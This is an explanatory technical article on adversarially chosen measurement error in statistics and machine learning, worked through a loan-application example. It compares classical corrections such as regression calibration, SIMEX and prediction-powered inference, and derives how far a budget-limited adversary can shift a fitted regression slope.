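# Adversarially chosen measurement error in machine learning and how it differs from random error

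## What makes a measurement error random, systematic or adversarial

Measurement error is the difference between the recorded value and the true value. Statisticians usually model it as random, like the scatter in repeated thermometer readings, or as a stable bias, like that of a kitchen scale that always reads two grams too high. In machine learning, where a computer fits a rule to past data and applies it to new cases, someone who has seen the data or the fitted rule may also choose the error to do the most damage. Researchers call such an error adversarial, and a correction meant for random error can fail against it.

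The income field of a loan application can contain all three kinds of error. The error is random if a clerk mistypes the figure, systematic if the form has no box for bonuses and so omits them for everyone, and adversarial if the applicant writes down whatever figure will get the loan.

### Values, errors and models

Suppose an applicant earns 3,000 a month (the true value), but the bank's file shows 3,500 (the recorded value). The measurement error is the recorded value minus the true value, here +500. *2.16 measurement error*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), gives nearly the same definition but notes that measurement error is not to be confused with a mistake, so a clerk's slip would not count. A bank that fits a model to its files has the same wrong number whether or not a mistake caused it, so it is more practical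 to count any gap between the recorded and true values as an error. The true value is often unavailable, and NIST, the US standards institute, points out that if the true value is unknowable, so is the error. A bank that never asks for payslips sees only the 3,500.

The bank also holds old applications and knows how each loan turned out. Income, age and existing debts are the inputs, or predictor variables. The label is the outcome the bank wants to predict, such as the amount repaid in the first year. A model is a function that turns inputs into a predicted label. During training, an algorithm fits the model to old applications with known labels; at prediction time, the bank applies the finished model to a new applicant. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish the same two stages in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and call the later one deployment. Errors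 can occur at either stage, and they can affect labels as well as inputs, as when a clerk records a repaid loan as a default.

The mean of a set of numbers is their sum divided by their count. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures spread in the original units. The correlation between two quantities runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely they follow a straight line. The least-squares slope is the slope of the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. If the slope of repayment on income is 0.1, predicted repayment rises by 10 for every extra 100 of income. Two quantities are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other.

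### Recovering a coefficient and predicting well

An economist may fit that line to estimate how much more borrowers repay when their true income is higher, which is the coefficient on true income. The bank fits it to forecast repayment accurately from the income on file. If all the recorded incomes are correct, the same line works for both purposes.

When the input has random error, the best slope for prediction differs from the true slope. *Causal Dantzig* (2017), a paper on causal inference, gives a simple example in which the outcome equals twice the input plus noise. An analyst who sees only a noisy version of the input gets a slope below 2, because random error shrinks the slope towards zero (attenuation). But this smaller slope gives, by definition, the best linear prediction of the outcome from the noisy input. So the economist, who wants the true slope, should correct it, while the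 bank, which only needs predictions, should use it as it is.

The bank's position depends on new applications containing the same sort of error as the old ones. If the bank adds a box for bonuses, or if applicants find out which figures the model scores highly, the old slope may no longer be the best one for new applications.

### What the error may depend on

Applicant $i$ has true income $x_i$ and recorded income $w_i = x_i + u_i$, where $u_i$ is the error. Random, systematic and adversarial errors differ in what $u_i$ may depend on.

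A random error comes from a chance process with no connection to the model. JCGM describes it as the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement, with an expected value that metrologists generally assume to be zero. In most statistical work, the strict version is classical error. *Covariate balancing with measurement error* (2024) gives the usual definition, in which the errors have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the underlying data. A clerk whose fingers slip as often upwards as downwards, for rich and poor applicants alike, produces something close to classical error. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) derives the attenuation formula under classical error but warns against generalising it, because differential error, which is linked to the outcome, can cause other kinds of bias.

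A systematic error has a stable pattern, which may depend on the true value. For example, if high earners get larger bonuses, a form without a bonus box understates their incomes by more. The pattern does not respond to the analyst, so it stays the same whichever model the bank chooses. JCGM notes that an analyst who knows a systematic error can correct for it, in this case by adding the bonuses back.

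An adversarial error may depend on anything that the person choosing it knows, including everyone's income, the outcomes, the fitted model and the cutoff for a loan. That person chooses it, within some limit, to make an estimate or a prediction as wrong as possible. An applicant who earns 3,000 and knows that the bank lends from 3,400 upwards will write at least 3,400. (Strictly, such an applicant wants the loan and does not care how wrong the model is otherwise, which makes this a milder case than sabotage.)

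A single error of 500 could be any of the three, since the clerk can be off by 500, the form can leave out a bonus of 500, and the applicant can add 500. The sign is little help, because the clerk's slips go both ways and a different form might overstate income by counting travel expenses as pay. The difference appears over many records, or when something in the bank's procedure changes. If the errors in 10,000 applications are independent with mean zero and a standard deviation of 500, they largely cancel, and the average recorded income is typically off by about 5. If the form leaves a bonus of 500 out of every file, the average is 500 too low, however many files the bank collects. If 300 of the applicants earn between 2,900 and 3,400 and each adds 500, the average rises by only 15, but all 300 end up on the wrong side of the cutoff.

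JCGM's vocabulary has no category for this last case, because it defines random error as what remains after subtracting the systematic part. That definition makes sense for an instrument that an analyst can read repeatedly under fixed conditions. Repeated readings of the applicant's figure would agree today, but the figure would change tomorrow if the bank moved its cutoff.

Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, separate dependence from size more formally. They fix one limit on how far an adversary may move the data and vary only its freedom within that limit. The most restricted adversary must add the same amount to every record. A freer one may let the change depend on the record, for example by raising only the incomes above the true mean. The freest may look at the whole sample, see that the sample mean is already too high, and push every record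 further up. The minimax risk, which is the smallest worst-case expected error that any estimator can guarantee, stays the same or rises with each gain in freedom, even though the limit on size does not change. Even the constant shift is adversarial here, because the adversary may choose it knowing the true answer, whereas the error from an ordinary form that omits bonuses is not chosen with that knowledge.

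### Four attributes of an adversary

An adversary is whoever or whatever chooses the error. Calling an error adversarial means little without saying what the adversary knows, what it may alter, how much it may alter, and what it is trying to achieve. The limit on alteration matters because an applicant who may report any income will defeat every model that uses income. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for much the same details in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They call this description a threat model, and it covers the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

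An adversary may have knowledge of both the model and the data. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the adversary knows everything about how the defence works, since designs tend not to stay secret. For training data, *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) also distinguishes adversaries by timing. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before deciding which records to change and how, while an oblivious one must decide before the sample exists. The weaker Huber contamination model, named after the statistician Peter Huber, also requires the corrupted records to be independent of one another.

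An adversary who sees the sample can have a large advantage over an oblivious one, who must act without seeing it. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, using an unusual procedure that counts the heads in a long series of fair coin flips and answers "yes" if the count is a multiple of 100. An adversary who can only bias the coin slightly in advance barely changes how often the answer is yes, but one who sees the flips can force a yes by altering at most 50 of them. The advantage can shrink when the analyst adapts. For adversaries who only insert records, Blanc and colleagues prove that the analyst can neutralise it by collecting a larger sample and running the procedure on a random part of it. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) later proved an equivalence that also covers adversaries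 who alter existing records. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* still reports sharp separations between the two kinds of adversary when the task is to test a mean, which is possible because the equivalence lets the analyst gather more data. The equivalence does not extend to random error such as a clerk's typing mistakes, because even an oblivious adversary picks the most harmful distribution within its limit.

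What an adversary can alter depends on its access. Vassilev and colleagues list several kinds, including control over training data, inputs at prediction time and the model's parameters. They treat control over labels separately because some attackers can change the inputs of training records but not the labels. For example, a loan applicant controls the income stated on one form, while a dishonest employee might control a hundred old files, including the record of who repaid.

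An adversary's budget limits the error it can introduce, and can be defined in several ways. Chao and Dobriban contrast a limit on the average distance between true and recorded values with a limit on the share of records that differ. An adversary might shift every income by 50 under the first limit, or replace one income in a hundred with any figure under the second. Carlini and colleagues mostly discuss a limit on the change to each input, such as a maximum change to any pixel of an image.

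The adversary's goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. Carlini and colleagues mention malware detection, where the defender may care only about harmful programs that pass as harmless. In the loan case, an attacker might want one approval, many bad approvals, or a false coefficient in the economist's study. The error that best serves one of these goals will usually not be the best for another.

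### A scanner with a fault and an attacker with a random number generator

Suppose a scanner reads incomes from paper forms, and a fault happens to make it add 500 to exactly those incomes that lie just below the bank's cutoff. No error of that size could do more harm, but by the criterion of dependence it is systematic, because the fault does not depend on the cutoff. If the bank raises the cutoff to 4,000, the scanner still adds 500 to the same incomes and most of the harm disappears, whereas an adversary would change the errors to suit the new cutoff. The bank can also scan forms with known incomes, learn the pattern and subtract it, and the fault will not change in response.

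Some authors would still speak of an adversary here. Chao and Dobriban use the word broadly enough to include natural causes, and a biased sensor is one of their opening examples. Their usage describes which errors their guarantees cover. A method that withstands every error of up to 500 also withstands the scanner's error, whatever caused it.

Conversely, error can be random even when the intent is hostile. Suppose an employee with a grudge has a computer draw a random number with mean zero for each file and adds it to the income, without looking at the incomes or outcomes. An analyst who learns the variance of these numbers can treat them like random typing errors. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) makes the same point mathematically, explaining that random perturbation of the inputs does not lead to an adversarial model because it only replaces the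 distribution of the data with a blurred copy. Deliberate noise can also be benign, as in differential privacy, where a data holder adds noise to protect individuals. *Adaptive Principal Component Regression with Applications to Panel Data* (2023) counts differential privacy among the kinds of corruption that ordinary measurement-error regression can describe.

If the employee first reads the files and picks which incomes to scramble, the error is a mixture, with random values in chosen places. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) mentions such intermediate adversaries and ranks the main types by strength. The weakest can only replace some records with fresh draws from the true distribution, while the strongest sees the sample and alters records at will. When a share $\eta$ of $n$ records is altered and there are $d$ quantities to estimate, the weakest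 adversary moves the sample mean by an amount of order $\sqrt{\eta d/n}$, but no estimator can avoid a term of order $\eta$ against the strongest. For one quantity and 10,000 records, 100 of them altered, these amounts are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

### Worst cases without an attacker

Much of the literature calls errors "adversarial" even when there is no attacker. *Gradient-Free Approaches is a Key to an Efficient Interaction with Markovian Stochasticity* (2026) studies algorithms that search for the minimum of a function using only its values, and allows each value to contain a non-random, "potentially adversarial" error up to a fixed size. Below a certain threshold, such errors do not affect the convergence guarantee. The errors could come from rounding, for example. Calling them adversarial means that the result holds for every error within the limit, including the most harmful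 one.

The minimax risk has the same structure. In symbols it is

$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\ \sup_{\text{permitted errors}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(\hat\theta, \theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the true quantity and $\hat\theta$ the analyst's estimator. The analyst picks the estimator with the smallest expected loss (inf) after allowing for the permitted error that makes this loss largest (sup). One can read this as a game against an opponent or as a promise about bad luck, and the mathematics is the same.

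Carlini and colleagues give a practical reason for testing a system against an adversary. Random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that never fails, because a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the fault. If a strong adversary searches for a failure and finds none, that is strong evidence that accidental failures are unlikely too. It isn't proof, because an exact search for the worst case usually takes too much computation, and an attack may fail because it was a poor one.

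Some uses don't require robustness to the worst case. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) compares adversarial robustness, where no permitted change to an input alters the model's answer, with probabilistic robustness, where at most a small share of the permitted changes do. Suppose a model rightly refuses an applicant a loan, but would approve it for exactly one of the 1,001 whole-number incomes within 500 of the true one. The model passes a probabilistic test that tolerates 1% and fails the adversarial one. The bank can probably accept this if the only threat is a clerk's typing errors, but not if applicants can keep submitting figures until one works.

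## What classical measurement-error models assume and correct

The errors-in-variables model is the standard statistical description of random error in an input. It consists of two equations,

$$W = X + U, \qquad Y = bX + e,$$

where $X$ is the true value of the predictor variable, $W$ the recorded value, $U$ the measurement error, $Y$ the outcome and $e$ the part of the outcome that $X$ does not explain. Each quantity is a deviation from its average, so the line needs no intercept. The model assumes that $X$, $U$ and $e$ are independent of one another, which makes $U$ a classical error.

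In the loan example, let $X$ be true income in thousands and $Y$ first-year repayment in hundreds. Suppose $b = 2$, $\text{Var}(X) = 1$, $\text{Var}(e) = 1$ and $\text{Var}(U) = 0.25$. An extra 1,000 of true income is associated with 200 more in repayment on average, and the clerk's typing errors have a standard deviation of 500.

### Why the slope shrinks

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is zero when they are independent, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The least-squares slope of $Y$ on $W$ is $\text{Cov}(W,Y)/\text{Var}(W)$. Putting the two equations into the numerator gives

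$$\text{Cov}(X+U,\ bX+e) = b\,\text{Var}(X) + \text{Cov}(X,e) + b\,\text{Cov}(U,X) + \text{Cov}(U,e) = b\,\text{Var}(X),$$

because independence makes the last three terms zero. The denominator is $\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(U)$. So the error leaves the numerator alone and enlarges the denominator, and the slope becomes

$$b \times \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(U)} = \lambda b.$$

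The fraction $\lambda$ is the reliability ratio. Here it is $1/1.25 = 0.8$, and the fitted slope is $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ instead of 2.

An applicant with a high recorded income is more likely than not to have a positive error. If incomes and errors follow normal distributions, applicants whose recorded income is 1,000 above average actually earn only 800 above average, and they repay 160 more than average rather than 200.

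More data makes the bank's estimate more precise but does not correct the coefficient. With 10,000 applications, the fitted slope has a standard error (its typical variation from sample to sample) of 0.012, so it will almost certainly lie between 1.56 and 1.64. However, $1.6W$ still forecasts repayment better than $2W$, with an average squared error of 1.8 against 2.0.

With several predictors, error in one can also distort the coefficients of others that the bank records perfectly. Suppose the bank adds age to the model, and that age has a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.5 with true income, and no effect of its own on repayment. The fitted coefficient on income falls to 1.5, and age gets a coefficient of 0.25 instead of zero, because it carries some of the information about income that the typing errors have destroyed. *Reflection on modern methods five myths about measurement error* (2020)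 therefore recommends caution in claiming even the direction of measurement error's effect, unless a formal correction or a quantitative bias analysis supports the claim.

### Random error in the outcome

Now suppose the clerk types incomes correctly but mistypes repayments, so that the file shows $Y + V$, where $V$ is independent of $X$ and $e$. The slope is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(X,\ Y+V)}{\text{Var}(X)} = b + \frac{\text{Cov}(X,V)}{\text{Var}(X)} = b.$$

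The error $V$ adds to $e$, increasing the scatter around the same line. If $\text{Var}(V) = 0.25$, the variance around the line rises from 1 to 1.25, and the standard error with 10,000 applications rises from 0.0100 to 0.0112. The bank could recover the lost precision with 25% more records. But this requires $V$ to be uncorrelated with $X$, which matters a good deal for labels from a machine-learning model.

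### Berkson, differential and systematic error

Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, is independent of the recorded value instead of the true one, so $X = W + N$, with $N$ independent of $W$. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Berkson and Classical Measurement Error Models* (Dellaporta and Damoulas, 2023) gives the example of a fixed prescribed dose ($W$) of which each patient absorbs a different amount ($X$). Another example is a study that assigns a group's average to each of its members. A bank that fills in the average income of an applicant's occupation would make roughly this error. Substituting into the outcome equation gives $Y = bW + (bN + e)$. Since $N$ is independent of $W$, the slope stays at 2 and only the scatter grows. An analyst who mistook this for classical error and divided by 0.8 would change a correct slope of 2 to 2.5.

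Differential error is related to the outcome even after taking the true value into account. For example, a clerk who knows which borrowers repaid well might round their incomes up. In the equations, $U$ is then correlated with $e$, and the slope becomes

$$\frac{b\,\text{Var}(X) + \text{Cov}(U,e)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(U)}.$$

With a covariance of 0.25 the fitted slope is 1.8, and with −0.25 it is 1.4. Differential error can even make a relationship appear where none exists. If income had no effect on repayment, classical error would leave the slope at zero, but a covariance of 0.25 would produce a slope of 0.2.

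The effect of a systematic error depends on its pattern. If everyone's recorded income is 300 too low, only the intercept changes. If each recorded income is a fifth too low, so that $W = 0.8X$, the slope rises from 2 to 2.5, because the same difference in repayment now corresponds to a smaller difference in recorded income.

Epidemiologists often rely on the rule that non-differential error biases an estimated effect towards zero. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* accepts that this is true on average but lists exceptions. One occurs when people report both the exposure and the outcome in the same questionnaire, so the errors in the two are related.

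### Why a correction needs outside information

According to *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, corrections require information beyond the main study data. In the loan example, if all the quantities are normally distributed, the bank can learn only three numbers about their spread from its file: $\text{Var}(W) = 1.25$, $\text{Cov}(W,Y) = 2$ and $\text{Var}(Y) = 5$. These depend on four unknowns, which are $b$ and the variances of $X$, $U$ and $e$. The true values fit the three numbers, but so do $b = 1.6$ and $\text{Var}(e) = 1.8$ with no measurement error, and $b = 2.5$ and $\text{Var}(U) = 0.45$ with income determining repayment exactly. However many files the bank collects, it cannot tell which slope from 1.6 to 2.5 is correct without other information.

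The simplest correction is to divide the fitted slope by the reliability ratio, which gives $1.6/0.8 = 2$. This assumes that the error is classical and that the analyst knows $\lambda$, or knows $\text{Var}(U)$ and can compute $\lambda = (1.25 - 0.25)/1.25$. An analyst who wrongly believed that $\text{Var}(U)$ was 0.5 would divide by 0.6 and get 2.67, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 1.6. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that even an analyst who knows the distribution of the noise can undo only the bias, not the extra variability. Dividing by 0.8 raises the standard error from 0.012 to 0.015, compared with 0.010 for correctly recorded incomes.

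### Validation samples and repeated measurements

A bank that doesn't know the reliability ratio can learn $X$ for a validation sample by asking 500 randomly chosen applicants for payslips. In regression calibration, the bank first uses this sample to fit a line that predicts $X$ from $W$, which in the example has a slope of 0.8. It then replaces each recorded income in the main file with the predicted true income, $0.8W$, and regresses repayment on that, which gives a slope of $1.6/0.8 = 2$.

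The method can work even when the error is not classical. If the form also understated each income by a fixed percentage, the line from $W$ to $X$ would correct for that too. However, the error must be non-differential, and the relationship between $X$ and $W$ must be the same in the validation sample as in the main file. The second condition would probably fail if the bank requested payslips only from applicants who looked suspicious. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* adds that the relationship must be linear with constant scatter, and that the calibration line should include all the important covariates (the other predictor variables). The review concerns studies of diet, where the reference measurement is often imperfect, and it recommends also doing a sensitivity analysis when that is the case.

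The covariates change the correction factor. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes a correction that multiplies the fitted coefficient by the variance of $W$ given the covariates, divided by that variance minus $\text{Var}(U)$. In the example with age, the variance of recorded income among people of the same age is 1, so the factor is $1/(1-0.25) \approx 1.33$, which brings the coefficient from 1.5 back to 2.

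Replicate measurements are easier to obtain because they don't require knowing the true value. Suppose two clerks type each income separately. If their errors are independent of each other and of the truth, the covariance between the two readings equals $\text{Var}(X)$, here 1, and dividing it by the variance of a single reading gives the reliability ratio of 0.8. But if both clerks copy from the same smudged form, their errors are no longer independent, and the shared part looks like true variation in income. With half of the error variance shared, the covariance is 1.125, the estimated ratio is 0.9, and the corrected slope is only 1.78. Repeating a measurement cannot reveal a purely systematic error, which is why the review of diet studies recommends a reference instrument whenever researchers suspect one.

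### Instruments and changes between groups

An instrumental variable $Z$ is correlated with the true input but not with the measurement error or with $e$. The income that an employer reports separately could serve for the loan data. Since $\text{Cov}(Z,Y) = b\,\text{Cov}(Z,X)$ and $\text{Cov}(Z,W) = \text{Cov}(Z,X)$, the ratio

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\text{Cov}(Z,W)}$$

equals $b$, and the analyst never needs to know $\text{Var}(U)$. If $\text{Cov}(Z,X) = 0.5$, the calculation is $1/0.5 = 2$. The instrument may be a poor measure of income, as long as its own errors are unrelated to the clerk's and it affects repayment only through true income. Dellaporta and Damoulas caution that even where a candidate exists, it is hard to make sure that it meets these conditions.

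*Causal Dantzig* avoids the need for an instrument by comparing data from two environments, such as two branches of the bank. Suppose true income has a variance of 1 at one branch and 3 at the other, and the clerks' errors have a variance of 0.25 at both. The covariance of recorded income and repayment is 2 at the first branch and 6 at the second, and the variance of recorded income is 1.25 and 3.25. Dividing the difference in covariance by the difference in variance gives $4/2 = 2$, because the error variance cancels in the subtraction. This requires the error distribution and the coefficient $b$ to be the same at both branches, and whatever makes incomes vary more at one branch must not affect repayment directly.

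### Adding more error, and measuring distance differently

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates the effect of measurement error by adding more of it. The analyst draws artificial errors with a known variance, adds them to the recorded values, refits the model and notes the new slope. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error*, the added variance is usually 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times $\text{Var}(U)$, with 100 repetitions at each level. In the loan example, the average slope falls from 1.60 with no added error to about 1.45, 1.33, 1.23 and 1.14. The analyst fits a curve to these five values and extends it back to the point where the total error variance is zero.

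SIMEX therefore assumes a known or well-estimated $\text{Var}(U)$, a correct form for the error, and a suitable curve. A straight line through the five slopes gives 1.81, a quadratic curve gives 1.94, and the exact attenuation formula gives 2. SIMEX is attractive, as *Does Timing Matter?* notes, because it works with almost any model, including ones too complicated for a formula like $\lambda b$, although the repeated fitting can take a lot of computation.

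Ordinary least squares minimizes the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line, whereas total least squares lets the points move horizontally too and minimizes the sum of the squared movements in both directions. It implicitly assumes that $U$ and $e$ have equal variances. In the example $\text{Var}(e)$ is four times $\text{Var}(U)$, and the method overshoots to 2.31. Deming regression, a variant that takes the ratio of the two variances as an input, returns exactly 2 when given the correct ratio of 4. That ratio is hard to know because $e$ includes all the real differences between borrowers with the same income, which no test of the clerk's typing would reveal. Dellaporta and Damoulas point out that total least squares also relies on normally distributed errors. Their Bayesian alternative starts from a guess about the error distribution and a degree of confidence in it, and does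 not require the guess to be right.

All these corrections assume that the errors relate to the other quantities in particular ways, and someone who chooses the errors after seeing the data can violate any of those assumptions.

### When a machine-learning model does the measuring

Researchers increasingly use the predictions of a machine-learning model as data. For example, they may estimate forest cover from satellite images and then measure how much forest disappears near new roads. The mismeasured variable here is the outcome. Error in the outcome leaves the slope unbiased only if it is uncorrelated with the predictor, and the errors of such models often vary with the predictor. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, give the example of a model that overestimates forest far from roads and underestimates it close to them. The term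 $\text{Cov}(X,V)/\text{Var}(X)$ is then nonzero and adds directly to the slope. If the error rises by 0.1 for each unit of distance from the road, the estimated effect of distance is 0.1 too high.

Sanford and colleagues call this differential error, using the term in a wider sense that covers any error linked to the predictor variable. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines it similarly loosely, as error whose size depends on "another variable".

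One proposed test for bias uses a set of points with hand-checked forest cover. The researcher subtracts the true value from the prediction at each point and regresses this error on $X$. If the checked points are representative, the resulting slope estimates the bias, and the researcher can subtract it from the slope in the main data.

Their main proposal is to train the forest model so that the bias does not arise. A second model, which they call the adversary, looks for a relationship between the prediction errors and $X$, such as distance from a road. The forest model minimizes

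$$L_p - \alpha L_a,$$

where $L_p$ is its own prediction loss, $L_a$ is the adversary's loss, and the weight $\alpha$ is the researcher's choice. In the simplest version the adversary is a straight line from $X$ to the error, and $L_a$ is the part of the squared error that the line leaves unexplained. If the total squared error stays constant, increasing the unexplained part must reduce the explained part, and with it the bias. "Adversarial" is the name of this training method, in which two models have opposing goals. Nobody chose the errors in the satellite data to do damage.

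The data came from 20,621 points in West Africa that earlier researchers had labelled from high-resolution images. Sanford and colleagues used points within 30 km of a road. They began with a simulation of 20,000 observations in which roads had no effect on forest, but a hidden terrain variable made roads less likely and made the satellite data look greener than the land was. Over 100 runs with 10,000 labelled points, the standard model wrongly linked roads to less forest, while the adversarial method and the simple subtraction gave estimates centred on zero. The bias was 0.025, and a researcher would need to label more than 2,500 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

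A second exercise used the real distances to the nearest road. The standard model exaggerated how much less forest there was close to roads. Both corrections recovered the slope from the hand labels, and the adversarial one was more precise. In the simulation, though, the simple subtraction did better when there were few labels.

These results come from a single region, and the bias in the simulation was added deliberately. The paper also reports that one run of the adversarial algorithm does not always succeed, and that a standard model, or the hand-labelled points alone, sometimes gives a better answer. The weight $\alpha$ must also be chosen carefully, because a model that predicted forest by tossing a coin would have errors unrelated to roads but would be useless.

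### Prediction-powered inference

The simple subtraction is a special case of a more general method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It combines a small sample of $n$ records that have true labels with a much larger sample of $N$ records that have only a model's predictions. To estimate the average outcome, the researcher takes the average prediction in the large sample and subtracts the average error in the small one:

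$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the model and $\tilde X_i$ are the inputs without labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second term the rectifier. If the model overestimates on average, the rectifier removes the excess, whatever its cause. For a regression slope, it is the slope of the prediction errors on $X$, as in the forest study.

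Good predictions make the estimate more precise because their errors vary less than the labels. Suppose half of all parcels of land have lost their forest, and a model misclassifies 5% of parcels, equally often in each direction. With 100 labelled parcels alone, the 95% confidence interval for the deforested share is about ±0.098. Adding predictions for another 10,000 parcels narrows it to about ±0.045.

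Angelopoulos and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference on 1,596 labelled parcels in the Amazon, hiding most of the labels at random in each of 100 trials. Treating the predictions as true values gave a narrow interval that did not contain the real rate of deforestation. Their method needed 21 labels to reject the hypothesis of no deforestation, compared with 35 when using labels alone. The size of the reduction depends on the quality of the predictions. The method needed 189 labels instead of 449 for a question about spiral galaxies, but 5,569 instead of 6,653 for one about income and health insurance.

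When the predictions are poor, the original version can give a less precise estimate than the labels alone would. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version that multiplies every prediction by an adjustable weight. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the predictions. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased, and with a suitable weight its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the labels alone.

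Unlike the classical corrections, the method assumes nothing about the form of the prediction errors. The basic version does require that the labelled and unlabelled records come from the same population and that the model was trained on other data. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the populations differ in a known way, for example by reweighting the labelled records. Without such an adjustment, a researcher who checked only parcels near villages would subtract the average error for those parcels, which could be quite wrong for remote forest.

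## How an adversarial error of the same size changes a fitted line

In the loan example, typing errors with a variance of 0.25 lowered the fitted slope of repayment on income from 2 to 1.6. Suppose a dishonest employee now chooses the errors, with the average squared error, $\text{E}[U^2]$, limited to 0.25, so that a typical change is still about 500. An employee who sees only the true incomes can move the slope anywhere from 1.33 to 4, and one who also sees the repayments, anywhere from 1.18 to 4.16.

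Shifting everyone's income by the same amount would use some of the budget but change only the intercept, so the errors below have mean zero. The budget is $t^2$, with $t = 0.5$. The other values are unchanged, with $b = 2$, $\text{Var}(X) = 1$ and $\text{Var}(e) = 1$, so $\text{Var}(Y) = 5$.

### When the adversary sees only the incomes

The employee can raise the slope by moving every income halfway towards the average. Someone who earns 1,000 above average then appears to earn 500 above it. The differences in recorded income halve while the differences in repayment stay the same, so the slope doubles from 2 to 4. Moving every income 50% further from the average instead lowers the slope to $2/1.5 \approx 1.33$.

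No other use of the budget does better. Let $c$ be the covariance of $X$ and $U$. If the employee spends the whole budget without looking at repayments, the fitted slope is

$$\frac{b(1+c)}{1+2c+t^2}.$$

For $t$ below 1, the slope falls steadily as $c$ rises, from $b/(1-t)$ at $c = -t$, the lowest possible value, to $b/(1+t)$ at $c = t$, the highest. Classical error is the case $c = 0$, which gives a slope of 1.6. At either extreme, the altered file looks just like one from a form that misstates incomes by a fixed proportion.

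### When the adversary also sees the repayments

An employee who edits old files knows which borrowers repaid more than their income would suggest. In the equations this is $e$, and the errors can now depend on it. To find the range of slopes, call the fitted slope $s$, so that $\text{Cov}(W,Y) = s\,\text{Var}(W)$. Since $X = W - U$ and $\text{Var}(X) = 1$,

$$b = s\,\text{Var}(W) - \text{Cov}(U,Y), \qquad 1 = \text{Var}(W) - 2\,\text{Cov}(U,W) + \text{Var}(U).$$

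Multiplying the second equation by $s$ and subtracting the first gives

$$s - b = \text{Cov}(U,\ Y - 2sW) + s\,\text{Var}(U).$$

The quantity $Y - 2sW$ has the same variance as $Y$, because $\text{Var}(Y) - 4s\,\text{Cov}(W,Y) + 4s^2\,\text{Var}(W)$ reduces to $\text{Var}(Y)$. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the covariance on the right lies between $-t\,\text{sd}(Y)$ and $t\,\text{sd}(Y)$ when the employee spends the whole budget. Solving for $s$ gives

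$$\frac{b - t\,\text{sd}(Y)}{1-t^2} \ \le\ s\ \le\ \frac{b + t\,\text{sd}(Y)}{1-t^2}$$

for any $t$ below 1. Spending less than the whole budget only narrows the range. With $\text{sd}(Y) = 2.236$ and $t = 0.5$, the ends are $0.882/0.75 = 1.18$ and $3.118/0.75 = 4.16$.

We can check the formula by writing down errors that reach each end. For the upper end, take $U = -0.494X + 0.078e$, which has a variance of $0.244 + 0.006 = 0.25$. The recorded income is then $W = 0.506X + 0.078e$. Its covariance with repayment is $1.012 + 0.078 = 1.09$, its variance is 0.262, and the slope is 4.16. To produce this error, the employee roughly halves everyone's distance from the average income and adds 78 for every 100 that a borrower repaid beyond expectation. For the lower end, $U = 0.166X - 0.472e$ has the same variance and gives a slope of 1.18, mostly by marking down the incomes of borrowers who repaid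 unexpectedly well.

A second check is to set $e$ to zero. Repayment then gives no information beyond income, so seeing it should not help the employee. Here $\text{sd}(Y) = b$, so the two ends become $b/(1+t)$ and $b/(1-t)$, as in the previous case.

### Small errors and erased slopes

| Typical size of error | Classical error | Adversary sees incomes | Adversary sees incomes and repayments |
|---|---|---|---|
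| 100 ($t = 0.1$) | 1.98 | 1.82 to 2.22 | 1.79 to 2.25 |
| 300 ($t = 0.3$) | 1.83 | 1.54 to 2.86 | 1.46 to 2.93 |
| 500 ($t = 0.5$) | 1.60 | 1.33 to 4.00 | 1.18 to 4.16 |

The ratio of the adversarial effect to the classical effect is largest when the errors are small. Classical errors of about 100 change the slope by 1%, while adversarial errors of the same size can change it by 10% or more. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation with Non-Classical Errors-in-Variables* (2024) describes how, in general, ignoring small errors that are uncorrelated with the true value causes a bias that grows with the square of their size. The adversarial bias grows in proportion to the size of the errors, so making them ten times smaller divides the classical bias by about 100 but the adversarial bias by only about 10.

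Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, call this rate the adversarial influence function. It is the largest change an adversary can cause in an estimate, divided by the size of the permitted alteration, as that size shrinks to zero. They calculate it mainly for estimates of a distribution's centre and spread. The same definition gives $\text{sd}(Y)$, or 2.24, for the slope in the loan example, while the corresponding figure for classical error is zero.

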